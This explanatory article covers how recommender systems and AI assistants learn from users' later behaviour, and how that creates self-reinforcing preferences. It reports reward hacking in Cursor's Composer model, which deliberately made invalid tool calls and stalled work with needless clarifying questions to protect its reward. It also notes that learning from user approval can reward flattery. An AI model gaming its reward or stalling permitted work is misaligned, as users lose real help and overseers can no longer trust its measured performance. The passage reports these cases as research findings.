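# Learning from other users' later behaviour and the self-reinforcing preferences it creates

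## The loop between prediction and behaviour

Recommender systems choose which films, products, songs or posts a website shows each visitor. AI assistants, which are built on large language models, answer questions and carry out tasks through conversation. Both predict what a person will want, partly from what other people in similar situations did after a suggestion or an answer, such as what they clicked, bought, kept, edited or complained about, and whether they came back. Data on this later behaviour is plentiful and easy to collect, but the system partly shapes the behaviour, since people can't click on a film they were never shown. When developers retrain a system on behaviour that its earlier suggestions helped bring about, they set up a feedback loop, and the system may end up predicting preferences it helped create.

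### The parts of the loop

Imagine an assistant that helps people learn the guitar.

1. The system observes what earlier users did. Of 100 learners, 30 later ask about electric guitars, unprompted.
2. It predicts what the next user will want. On this record, the next learner has a 30% chance of asking about electric guitars.
3. It acts on the prediction. The assistant starts suggesting electric guitars to all learners.
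4. It records the response. Of the next 100 learners, 45 ask about electric guitars.
5. Its developers retrain it on the new record, and the prediction for the next learner rises to 45%.

Then the cycle starts again. The 30 had thought of electric guitars on their own, but the 45 include both people who would have asked anyway and people who asked because of the suggestion. The two groups look the same in the log.

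Researchers divide the cycle in slightly different ways. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, divide it into three repeating steps: recommending items, collecting responses and retraining the model. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020), a survey, describes a loop between users, data and model in which users' interests change as well as their behaviour.

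*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that the same loop exists in conversation, with some differences. A social media feed learns from which of the visible items users choose. Users tell an assistant what they are worried about or want to do, and the assistant can ask a question that draws out more, then write a new reply around the answer. It can therefore influence a person's next request within a single conversation, before anyone retrains the model. The paper offers this as a conceptual comparison and does not measure whether the conversational loop is stronger.

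Collaborative filtering uses other people's behaviour to make a prediction about one person. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky) traces the term to the developers of Tapestry, which it calls the first recommender system. *Empirical Analysis of Predictive Algorithms for Collaborative Filtering* (Breese, Heckerman and Kadie, 2013), an early comparison of such methods first presented in 1998, states the underlying assumption that one can guess what someone will enjoy by finding people of similar taste and suggesting their favourites. The method needs no knowledge of the items themselves. The guitar assistant uses a very crude version, in which "similar" means only that the other person was also learning the guitar.

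Some systems collect explicit feedback by asking people for ratings, such as stars or a thumbs-up. Most of the available data is implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that the system treats as a sign of liking. Hu and colleagues, who built a recommender for television programmes, acknowledged that this inference is unreliable. A customer may have bought the item as a gift, or the television may be on while the viewer sleeps. The absence of behaviour is even harder to interpret, because a viewer who did not watch a programme may dislike it or may never have heard of it. Breese and colleagues had already noted that the gaps in such records are not random, because people are more likely to open, and so to rate, the things they like. A recommender also affects where the gaps fall, since its recommendations determine much of what people get the chance to open.

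### Seeing, choosing, preferring, endorsing

Asking about electric guitars, wanting them and benefiting from them are different things, though they are easy to confuse. If 45 learners asked about electric guitars, it doesn't follow that all 45 want one or would benefit from one.

| | In the guitar case | Does the log contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| What a person saw (exposure) | The assistant suggested electric guitars | Yes, if developers store the suggestions |
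| What the person chose | The learner asked about them | Yes |
| What the person prefers | The learner likes electric guitars better than acoustic ones | No, the system infers it |
| What the person would endorse on reflection | The learner, thinking it over, is glad to want one | No |

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. Under the idea of "revealed preference", which goes back to Paul Samuelson in 1938, someone who chooses one option over another shows that they prefer it. But this only reveals preferences among the available options. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, note that the choices open to a user at any moment restrict their behaviour, which makes their preferences harder to infer. For example, if a learner has never come across a banjo, their choices don't show whether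 they would like to play one.

Asking people directly does not obviously work better. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used a public dataset in which 1,396 participants first reported how much seven qualities of an AI response mattered to them, then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Among responses to the same prompt, features the survey had not asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were associated with ratings at least as strongly as textual proxies for the seven qualities were. Participants' stated priorities tracked how they perceived the responses but revealed little about which concrete features earned high ratings. Training on the ratings could therefore produce a rather different assistant from following the stated priorities, and the data do not settle which would be closer to what those people prefer.

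People do not always endorse their own preferences on reflection. Ashton and Franklin call a preference about one's own preferences a meta-preference, and their plainest example is the guilty pleasure, such as a film that a person enjoys but wishes they did not. Conversely, one of the two dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, so a recommender that gradually changed his taste would be doing so with his approval. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (2024) similarly distinguishes revealed preferences, which are choices among the options people happen to notice, from considered preferences, which are the choices they would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. Many people deplore the angry tone of online debate but still engage with the posts that feed it, and click data record only the engagement. According to *Functional Misalignment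 in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026), high-volume behavioural data generally overrepresent fast, emotional reactions.

A serious objection to all this sorting is that it assumes a preference exists before the choice and could be measured with a good enough instrument. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of psychology and economics that challenge this assumption. People often form a preference on the spot, the wording of a question changes their answer, and choosing something can itself raise their opinion of it. On this view, there may have been no fact about how many of the 100 learners "really" preferred electric guitars before the subject came up. That seems right for weak and unfamiliar preferences, which probably include most learners' views on guitars. It makes the distinction between choosing and preferring harder to apply, but one can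 still ask whether a learner would pick the electric guitar from a different list, or next month. Kanwal and Tran keep reflective endorsement as one of the standards for judging how a system influences people because they think some influence is unavoidable.

### Predictions that fulfil or defeat themselves

Performative prediction is prediction that influences the outcome it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates this with a video platform. A model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the platform displays it prominently. This makes the visitor more likely to watch it, which helps make the prediction true.

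*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much showing a title to Netflix users increases viewing, using data from about two million American users over five weeks. Showing a title to an average user roughly triples the chance that the user watches it. The study also compared a user whom the system chose to show a title with an average user who did not see it. Just over half of the difference in their chances of watching (51.3%) arose because the chosen user was already more inclined to watch the title. Another 41.9% arose because recommendations work better on the people the system chooses for them. The effect of exposure on an average user accounted for the remaining 6.8%.

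These figures come from a statistical model, although its forecasts of how viewers switch between titles agreed well with a randomised experiment (a correlation of 0.86). Five of the six authors worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it. The model infers viewers' inclinations from their past viewing, which earlier recommendations influenced, so some of the 51.3% may be an effect of those recommendations, and five weeks of data cannot show how much.

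A traffic forecast can have the opposite effect. A navigation service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers switch to it, and it fills up. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) describes this as over-reaction: if all drivers get the same report, more of them may switch to the alternative road than are needed to balance traffic between the two.

Whether this happens depends on who is driving. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) ran a game with two identical roads, on which a trip took 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly and close to 100 if they all took the same road. In one condition, the drivers were 50 AI agents built on a single model, and most of them were using the same road when the researchers began sending them the previous day's travel times. Between 96% and 100% of the agents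 then chose the road that had been emptier, and jammed it. Twelve groups of 20 human drivers who received similar reports stayed near an even split and averaged about 62 minutes. Some people habitually followed the report and others habitually went against it, which may have kept the roads in balance, though the experiment did not isolate the cause.

The agents had become crowded in the first place because of a different self-defeating forecast. Their daily message named the emptier road and warned that many drivers were expected to switch to it. Only about 4% then switched, so the road stayed nearly empty and the average trip took 95 minutes, against 64 when the message named the road without the warning. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains the general point with two types of people: "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others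 to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Forecasts of traffic jams tend to fail because drivers act as hermits, whereas a forecast of a bank run can start one because depositors act as trackers.

### Can a public forecast be right?

The problem is much older than recommender systems. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that an economic forecast published with enough authority would change the activity it predicted and so invalidate itself. He compared the difficulty to Sherlock Holmes fleeing Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride to Dover and waits there, Holmes should get off early, but Moriarty can work that out too, and so on without end.

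Two papers of 1954 answered him, one by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani on prices, the other by Herbert Simon on election forecasts. Grunberg and Modigliani separated private predictions, which nobody hears and which therefore change nothing, from public ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner restate the argument compactly. Write ŷ for the published forecast and y for the outcome, both between 0 and 1, and let the response function R give the outcome that each forecast produces:

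y = R(ŷ)

The forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). Suppose that when a share ŷ of drivers is forecast to take a certain road, the share that actually takes it is R(ŷ) = 0.9 − 0.8ŷ. A forecast of 0 brings 90% of drivers, and a forecast of 90% brings 18%. A forecast of 50% brings 50%, so it is correct even though everyone has read it. A correct forecast always exists if R is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Drawn in a square, the curve of R then runs unbroken from the left edge to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal on which forecast and outcome are equal.

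Proving that a correct public prediction exists is a modest result. Palacio-Vera stresses that to find it, a forecaster would have to know the whole response function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, showed that in a more general model of an economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

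The guitar assistant has a small version of the same problem. Its prediction of 30% led to 45 requests in 100, so the prediction was wrong by the time anyone could check it. Retraining on 45% will in turn change what the assistant does next. Whether the prediction settles at a stable value depends on how strongly requests respond to it. Even a prediction that matched its own result would not show why people were asking.

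### What the 45 requests leave undecided

Fifteen more learners asked about electric guitars after the assistant began suggesting them. With groups of 100, chance alone would produce a gap that wide a few times in every hundred comparisons. Something else, such as a popular film about a rock band, might also have made the second group differ from the first. Even if the suggestion did cause the rise, there are still three possible explanations.

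Learners' tastes may have changed because they heard more about electric guitars and came to like them. Their information may have improved, since some had always wanted an instrument they could practise through headphones at night and had not known that an electric guitar would let them. Or they may have taken what was in front of them, and would have asked just as readily about ukuleles. Ashton and Franklin describe a similar difficulty in general terms. When a system's predictions fit better after a few rounds of retraining, it is hard to tell whether the system understands people more accurately, their preferences have moved, or it has trained them to act in ways that suit its objective.

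What the figure of 45 means depends on which explanation is right. If information improved, 45 is a better estimate than 30 of what learners wanted all along. If tastes changed, 45 may describe the present learners correctly, but it doesn't show what they would have wanted without the assistant. If learners simply took what was suggested, 45 measures the influence of the suggestion, and a system that treats it as a measure of taste will overestimate how much learners want electric guitars. Even far better data than a count of requests can leave a similar ambiguity. A recommendation on Netflix may work by making viewers aware of a title or by telling them something about its quality. Zielnicki and colleagues combine both effects in a single term and decline to make precise claims about whether viewers are better off.

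Switching the suggestion off for a third group of 100 new learners would not separate the three explanations either, because under all of them learners would probably ask at about the old rate of 30. A better test would remove the suggestion for learners who had already seen it and follow what they did next. Those whose tastes or information had changed would tend to stay interested, while those who had chosen the subject only because it was suggested would mostly drop it.

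## How recommenders and assistants learn from what other users did next

The guitar assistant learned from a simple count of requests. Systems in actual use draw on more of the recorded behaviour, with methods that range from counting which items users choose together to retraining an assistant several times a day.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting joint choices | Each person's choices, in no order | Items that people with similar choices also chose | In commercial use |
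| Next-item prediction | Each person's choices, in order | A probability for every possible next item | In commercial use |
| Experience levels | Dated ratings | A predicted rating that depends on how far along the user is | Research |
| Training on a product in use | Whether people accept, keep or complain about the output | An updated assistant | In use at Cursor, a code editor |
| Training on next messages | Conversations, with the user's reply to each answer | An updated assistant | Research |
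| Shared reward models | Many people's choices between pairs of answers | A score for each answer, adjusted to the user | Research |

### From joint choices to the next choice

The oldest approach uses what people chose but not when they chose it. Suppose 20 of the 100 guitar learners asked about amplifiers, and 16 of those 20 (80%) also asked about electric guitars, compared with 30% of all learners. It seems, then, that the assistant should suggest an electric guitar to anyone who mentions an amplifier.

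If 14 of the 16 had asked about the electric guitar before the amplifier, they wanted an amplifier for a guitar they had already chosen. That leaves six learners who asked about an amplifier without having first asked about an electric guitar. Only two of them later asked about the guitar, which is close to the rate for everyone else.

*Using Temporal Data for Making Recommendations* (Zimdars, Chickering and Meek, 2013; first presented in 2001) proposed treating a person's choices as a time series, a sequence in which earlier values help to predict the next. The method turns every choice in every history into a training example. The target is that choice, and the inputs are the few choices just before it, in order, plus a list of everything the person had chosen up to then. The idea came from the language models of the time, which predicted a word from the few words before it.

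Zimdars and colleagues tested models that used the order of page visits on data from two websites, Microsoft Research and the news channel MSNBC. On both, these models were better than models that ignored order at ranking the pages a visitor might open next. They were no better at estimating the probability of the page the visitor actually opened, and most were worse. On MSNBC, models that looked back three or five pages ranked pages no better than those that looked back one. The researchers suspected that the site's links explained this, since a visitor is most likely to click on something on the current page. Television has a similar constraint, because a viewer can't switch to a programme that isn't on. An ordered record therefore reflects what was available next as well as what people wanted.

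Recommenders now use neural networks instead of the decision trees of 2001, and many of these networks are the same type as today's language models. Recommenders still turn a user's history into probabilities for the next item, although generative ones produce the item's code token by token instead of scoring a list of items.

Zimdars and colleagues also tried separate models for people with short and long histories. Heavy users may have differed from casual ones from the start, or everyone may start out similar and change over time, in which case the early part of a heavy user's history is good evidence about a newcomer. The researchers thought the second explanation more plausible for websites but did not have time to compare the two.

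### Acquired tastes

If people's tastes change in similar ways with experience, the best way to predict what a newcomer will like later is to look at what earlier users liked after they had been at the same stage. *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs* (McAuley and Leskovec, 2013) describes a recommender built on this idea. It gives the example of *Seven Samurai*, which would be a mistake to recommend to someone just because they enjoy other action films, though they may well enjoy it once they have seen more films.

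Their starting point is a standard recommender, which predicts user u's rating of item i as

rating(u, i) = α + β_u + β_i + γ_u · γ_i

Here α is a baseline for all ratings, β_u reflects how generously the user rates, and β_i reflects how well people like the item. The last term is the product of γ_u and γ_i, two lists of five numbers that the system fits to the data, and it is high when the user's tastes match the item's qualities. McAuley and Leskovec gave each of these quantities five versions, one for each level of experience, so a beer can have one β_i among novices and another among experts.

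Nobody labels the users as novices or experts. The system works out the levels and the recommenders together:

1. Taking a provisional level for every rating as given, it fits five recommenders, one per level, with a penalty on abrupt differences between neighbouring levels.
2. Taking the five recommenders as given, it goes through each user's ratings in date order and finds the sequence of levels with the smallest total squared error. A user's level can stay put or rise, but never fall.
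3. It repeats both steps until the levels stop changing.

Some users move through the levels quickly, some never reach the top, and some behave like experts from their first review. If two people reviewed the same wine years apart but were at the same level when they did, data from each can help make predictions about the other.

The data were about 15 million ratings by 1.1 million users of five beer, wine, food and film sources, each covering at least ten years. Users' tastes might also change because the whole community's tastes shift, so the researchers built a comparison model in which all users passed through five stages on the same dates. The table gives the mean squared error on users' most recent reviews, with ratings rescaled to a maximum of 5.

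| | Ratings (millions) | Standard recommender | Shared stages | Personal levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeerAdvocate | 1.6 | 0.452 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| RateBeer | 2.9 | 0.496 | 0.458 | 0.406 |
| Amazon fine foods | 0.6 | 1.582 | 1.529 | 1.475 |
| Amazon films | 7.9 | 1.379 | 1.371 | 1.051 |
| CellarTracker (wine) | 2.0 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

On average, personal levels cut the error by 14% compared with the standard recommender and by 10% compared with shared stages. The gain was largest for films, probably because film reviewers range from novices to experts, whereas people who join a beer-rating site tend to know something about beer already.

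This is good evidence that ratings shift with experience in a direction many users share, but weaker evidence that the model can predict tastes far ahead. For each test rating, the model used the experience level of the same user's nearest rating in the training data. The test therefore measured how well the model predicted what people would like at roughly the level they had reached, not what a novice would like three levels later.

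To find acquired tastes, McAuley and Leskovec subtracted each item's appeal to novices from its appeal to experts, β_i(5) − β_i(1). On RateBeer the difference was positive for almost all strong ales and negative for almost all lagers, with gaps of up to half a star. Yet they found a lack of products that experts liked and novices disliked. Novices also preferred the ales to the lagers, but less strongly than experts did. An acquired taste in this sense is a growing enthusiasm for something that novices already rate fairly well. The data may understate how often people come to like something they first disliked, since a drinker who found a first bitter ale revolting had little reason to review it.

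People who later abandoned the sites had started at about the same level as those who stayed but progressed more slowly. The data on experienced users therefore comes mostly from people who kept going, and it may mislead a system about a newcomer who is about to lose interest. Experts also agreed with one another more than novices did about the same products. Their palates may have developed, or years on the site may have taught them which beers its members admire. McAuley and Leskovec treat "experience" as an interpretation of a number that can only rise over time, and they don't claim that experts judge better.

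### Training an assistant while people use it

People can paste an assistant's output into a document, correct it or delete it, which they can't do with a film. Cursor has published accounts of two systems that train on such behaviour while its customers work. Both use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well.

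The first, Cursor Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

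0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training on this reward teaches the model when to show nothing, and nobody has to build a separate predictor of acceptance.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, but the share that users accepted was 28% higher, so they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all the gain came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected, which matters because the tool interrupts people as they type.

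The method requires a feedback loop because its mathematics holds only for behaviour that the current version of the model has produced. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users before it can train the next. In September 2025, this took one and a half to two hours for Tab.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Composer, Cursor's model for carrying out whole programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words or code) from people's sessions with the current version and converts their responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. Each round takes about five hours. Training on real sessions is attractive because developers can simulate a computer quite faithfully, but not the person overseeing the work, who is much harder to simulate.

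Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions over the same period. Edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and response delays fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, and Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error. The first two results measure the kind of user response that Composer's training rewards, so they show that training can improve the measures it targets but are weaker evidence that the code got better.

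Training also produced two habits that protected Composer's reward without helping users, a problem known as reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the formatted instructions Composer sends to other programs to read files or run commands. Cursor at first threw away examples with invalid calls, so they carried no penalty. On tasks Composer was likely to fail, an invalid call therefore scored better than a real attempt, and Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

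Composer's other habit, which was harder to spot, was putting off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. It learned to do this because part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Some clarifying questions are useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. The rate of editing fell until Cursor noticed and changed the formula.

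Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed in live use than in simulation, because real users are trying to get something done. In both of these cases, however, the flaw lay in how Cursor translated behaviour into rewards, and the company's monitoring exposed the needless questions. Jackson and colleagues add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, which is far from certain. A gradual change in the kind of code that programmers are willing to keep would not show up as a fall in the editing rate.

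### Learning from the next message

Most conversations with an assistant leave no edit to track, but the user often writes back. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 paper from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues began by using an AI model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of messages opened a conversation, and in 40% the user moved on to something new. In another 27%, the user tried again with feedback, such as a correction or a request for more detail, and in 5% the user repeated the request without any. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction.

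Reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI) has two variants. In the first, the model uses the user's feedback to rewrite an unsatisfactory answer, and training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. The second covers requests that drew no feedback. The model drafts 64 answers, and a separate model, called a reward model, scores them against a "persona" (a short summary of what the user seemed to want in earlier conversations) and picks the best and the worst.

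Jin's team started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. An AI judge preferred the model's answers to ChatGPT's original ones 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% of the time after training on the rewrites. Ten human raters preferred the two trained versions to the untrained one in 73% and 74% of comparisons.

The users' feedback explains only part of the improvement. In a control condition, the model was given neither the feedback nor its first attempt, and its new answers still reached 46.3%, so about 14 of the 19.5 points of improvement did not depend on the follow-up messages. Filtering mattered even more. When Jin and colleagues left out the reward models that screened the rewrites for quality, most of the improvement disappeared, because the logs contain harmful feedback, contradictory feedback and many poor prompts. In practice, then, which users' complaints count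 depends on a model of what people in general prefer.

RLHI has also been tested only on fixed logs, not in a live loop. The researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers in the log with answers from Llama, so the users had reacted to different answers from those in the training data. They expect major gains from an assistant that learns continually from its own conversations.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without rewrites and reward models. They start from the observation that a model often answers better once it has seen the user's complaint. Write x for the conversation so far, y for the model's answer and o for the user's next message. After the user replies, the same model goes back over its answer with o added to the prompt and computes how likely it would now be to write each token. The learning signal for token y_i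 is the log-ratio

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

where π is the probability that the model assigns to the token and y_<i is the part of the answer before it. Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. The model becomes more like the version of itself that has read the reply, hence the name self-distillation.

In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model answers YES and adds that water is wet, and the user complains about the extra words. Suppose the model gave the first extra word a probability of 0.8 originally, and gives it 0.2 when the complaint is added to its context. Then A_i = log(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4, so training discourages the word. If the user had changed the subject instead, the two probabilities would have been nearly the same, and training would have barely changed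 the model.

The gains from training on real conversations were small but fairly consistent. Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations, which other researchers had selected because they contained feedback, raised the open model Qwen3-8B's score from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which an AI judge compares answers with a reference model's. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. Training on a random sample of conversations produced gains about half as large. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained eight points on AlpacaEval but lost about one on hard maths and coding questions.

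The same procedure can adapt a model to one person. After 200 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version in over 95% of comparisons. When the researchers reversed the simulated user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. One AI model both simulated the user and judged the results. Adapting to a real person would probably be harder, because real people complain less often and less consistently.

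Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, this signal leads the model to maximise the user's own hidden reward. They acknowledge that the signal can't distinguish a user who is correcting a mistake from one who is pushing the model towards misleading or unsafe answers. Even learning from sincere approval is risky, because it can reward flattery.

### Borrowing from similar users

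One person's record is usually too short to learn much from, which is the problem that collaborative filtering addresses. Several research groups have applied the same idea to reward models. The usual training data are comparisons, in which people see two answers and pick one. The model gives each answer a score r, and the chance that someone prefers answer a to answer b is

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_a − r_b))

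If developers pool everyone's comparisons, they get a single score per answer, which serves people with minority tastes badly. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces that score with several base scores shared by all users and a set of weights for each user. Suppose answer A has base scores of 3 and 1, and answer B has 1 and 2. A user with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 values A at 2.8 and B at 1.1, and should pick A about 85% of the time. A user with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 values A at 1.4 and B at 1.8, and should pick B about 60% of the time. Earlier users' comparisons determine the base scores, so a new user needs to supply only enough comparisons to estimate their own weights.

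*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) presents the method closest to classic collaborative filtering. It builds a network that links users to the answers they liked or disliked. A new user's profile is a weighted average of the profiles of people who liked the same answers, with more weight given to those whose predicted choices agree with the new user's own. The test data contained four constructed groups of users, who cared most about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or following instructions. After 16 comparisons from each new user, CoPL picked the preferred answer 61.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for a pooled model and 61.3% for a version of CoPL that had access to each user's group. In a simpler test with two groups, the pooled model did no better than chance on the pairs the groups disagreed about.

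*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) describes PReF, a method that also uses weighted base scores but chooses which comparisons to show a new user. Each time, it picks a pair of answers for which the current estimate is most uncertain. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way were as informative as more than 40 random ones. In a test with 28 volunteers, PReF estimated each person's weights from 15 comparisons. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the tailored answer to GPT-4o's default answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

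The volunteers in that study were real, but the base scores came from AI models playing earlier users with assigned traits, such as a liking for long or short answers. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users on a larger scale, for an assistant that offers help unprompted. It trains the assistant on a week of simulated daily life for each of 1,000 invented people, then adjusts it to the real user on that user's own device. The 34 people who tried it reported more satisfaction and trust as it adapted. Simulation lets the assistant learn about people before it has any real users, but it also learns whatever the simulating model gets wrong about them.

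CoPL, LoRe and PReF all learn from explicit comparisons. To apply them to later behaviour, an assistant would first have to decide what a deleted paragraph or an abandoned chat implies about the answer.

### What the signals leave out

An edit may persist because it is good or because nobody has looked at it closely. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour, before many bugs would be found. Methods that learn from the next message learn nothing from people who don't send one, whether they left satisfied or gave up. Kleine Buening and colleagues drew their training data from a set of roughly 20,000 conversations, but about 6,000 of those ended after a single answer and so contributed nothing.

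Ratings and comparisons avoid that gap, but they don't record why a person liked an answer. Chen and colleagues analysed people's stated priorities and ratings in a dataset called PRISM. Each standard deviation of extra answer length went with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale, a stronger association than for any other feature they measured, including relevance to the question (3.7). Participants had put the importance of safety at 80 out of 100 on average, yet cautionary phrases made almost no difference to their ratings. They may still have cared about safety, because such phrases were also a poor guide to which answers they perceived as safe. Similarly, they may have been rating substance rather than length, since they perceived longer answers as more informative. A reward model trained on these ratings could still learn to favour length itself.

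Participants who asked in their own words for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones, whereas their general priorities among the surveyed qualities did not predict this. This is encouraging for methods that learn from users' messages, but explicit requests were not common. The researchers' coding rules detected a request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer ones from 24%, though they missed many indirect requests.

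It is less clear how much a system gains by learning about individuals. In the PRISM data, LoRe predicted new users' choices with 71.0% accuracy after about four comparisons each, against 61.0% for a pooled model. Using the same dataset, Chen and colleagues found that personal information of any kind improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general improved them by 1.11 points. They also found stable differences between people, above all in how much they valued length, but a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate these differences well.

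The two studies selected their comparisons differently, and LoRe uses a language model's internal representation of each answer, which may capture differences in taste that a dozen measured features miss. Its accuracy also rose as new users supplied more comparisons, so the personal weights helped, but some of its lead may come from a richer shared model than the pooled baseline. Another study, cited by Chen and colleagues, re-recruited 530 PRISM participants after two years and found that training on a person's own choices was only marginally better than training on pooled data. LoRe's ten-point advantage is therefore probably a poor guide to what personal data would add in general. For someone who has had only a few conversations with an assistant, its predictions will depend mostly on how other people behaved, including how they responded to its earlier versions.

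## How predictions change what people choose and like

When the assistant began suggesting electric guitars, requests rose from 30 to 45 in every 100 learners, but nobody could tell why from the log. Experiments can help explain such changes because researchers can randomly assign the suggestions people see, and can ask people what they think as well as record what they do. In most of the experiments below, predictions and other people's visible choices changed behaviour, sometimes by a lot. Far fewer experiments show that anyone came to like something they would not otherwise have liked.

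### Being shown a film and being recommended it

The Netflix study described earlier could not separate the effect of making viewers aware of a title from the effect of telling them something about it. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to separate these effects on MovieLens, a free, non-commercial website that recommends films but does not stream them.

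1. For each user, the researchers took the 750 unseen films with the highest predicted ratings and went down the list in threes. Of each three, they put one film at random in a control group, one in an exposure-only group and one in a recommendation group.
2. When the user visited, a survey showed ten posters from the exposure-only and recommendation groups. For each film they had not seen, users said what rating they expected to give it and how sure they were.
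3. The eight "top picks" on the user's home page came only from the recommendation group.

The site therefore estimated that the three groups suited the user equally well. The main analysis covered 1,006 people over about six months in 2021. Among films that came up in the survey or the top picks, and the films grouped with them, users watched about 1.2% of the control films. Exposure alone raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and recommendation raised it by a further 1.8, to 3.2%.

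MovieLens can't observe what people watch, so these figures use a strict measure based on the viewing dates users reported. When the researchers counted new ratings instead, exposure alone added 1.1 points and recommendation another 1.3. The exposure effect was probably larger than under the strict measure partly because some people saw a poster in the survey and rated a film they had watched long before.

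Aridor and colleagues conclude that recommendations work largely by informing people. Recommending a film raised the chance that a user opened its details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%, while exposure alone made no difference. The 2026 version of the study, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, also finds that information matters more than exposure, and that it influences less experienced consumers most.

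The measured changes in belief are too small to explain much of the extra viewing. On average, a recommendation had no detectable effect on how sure people were or how close their expected rating was to the site's prediction. For people who had been as unsure as the scale allowed, it moved the expected rating about 0.05 points closer to the prediction. An extra point of expected rating was associated with about one percentage point more viewing, so a shift of 0.05 would account for about 0.05 of the 1.8 percentage points of extra viewing. The accompanying fall in uncertainty would account for about another 0.05.

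These figures may be too low because the researchers could measure a change in belief only for films the user had not yet watched, which left out anyone the recommendation had persuaded to watch straight away. But the top picks also came first on the home page, with a predicted rating and a link, whereas the survey showed a poster and a title that users could not click. Some of the effect that the study attributes to information may therefore come from more effective exposure.

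Either way, the experiment shows that users' choices changed, but their tastes may not have, because the films it compared were equally suitable. The participants were volunteers with more than 100 ratings each, so the results may not apply to new users.

### Seeing what others chose

A recommender that ranks items by popularity passes on other people's choices directly. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) tested the effect of this on a market with 14,341 participants, recruited mostly from a website for teenagers. The participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided among eight separate "worlds", which all started with no downloads, and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded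 each song.

In all eight worlds, downloads were more concentrated on a few songs than they were among people who chose independently. The winners also varied more from world to world. To measure this, the researchers averaged the differences in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. A song with 2%, 4% and 8% of downloads in three worlds, for example, would score 4 percentage points. The songs were the same and the participants were assigned at random, so chance differences in early downloads must have influenced the later ones. The best songs, judged by their popularity among independent listeners, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

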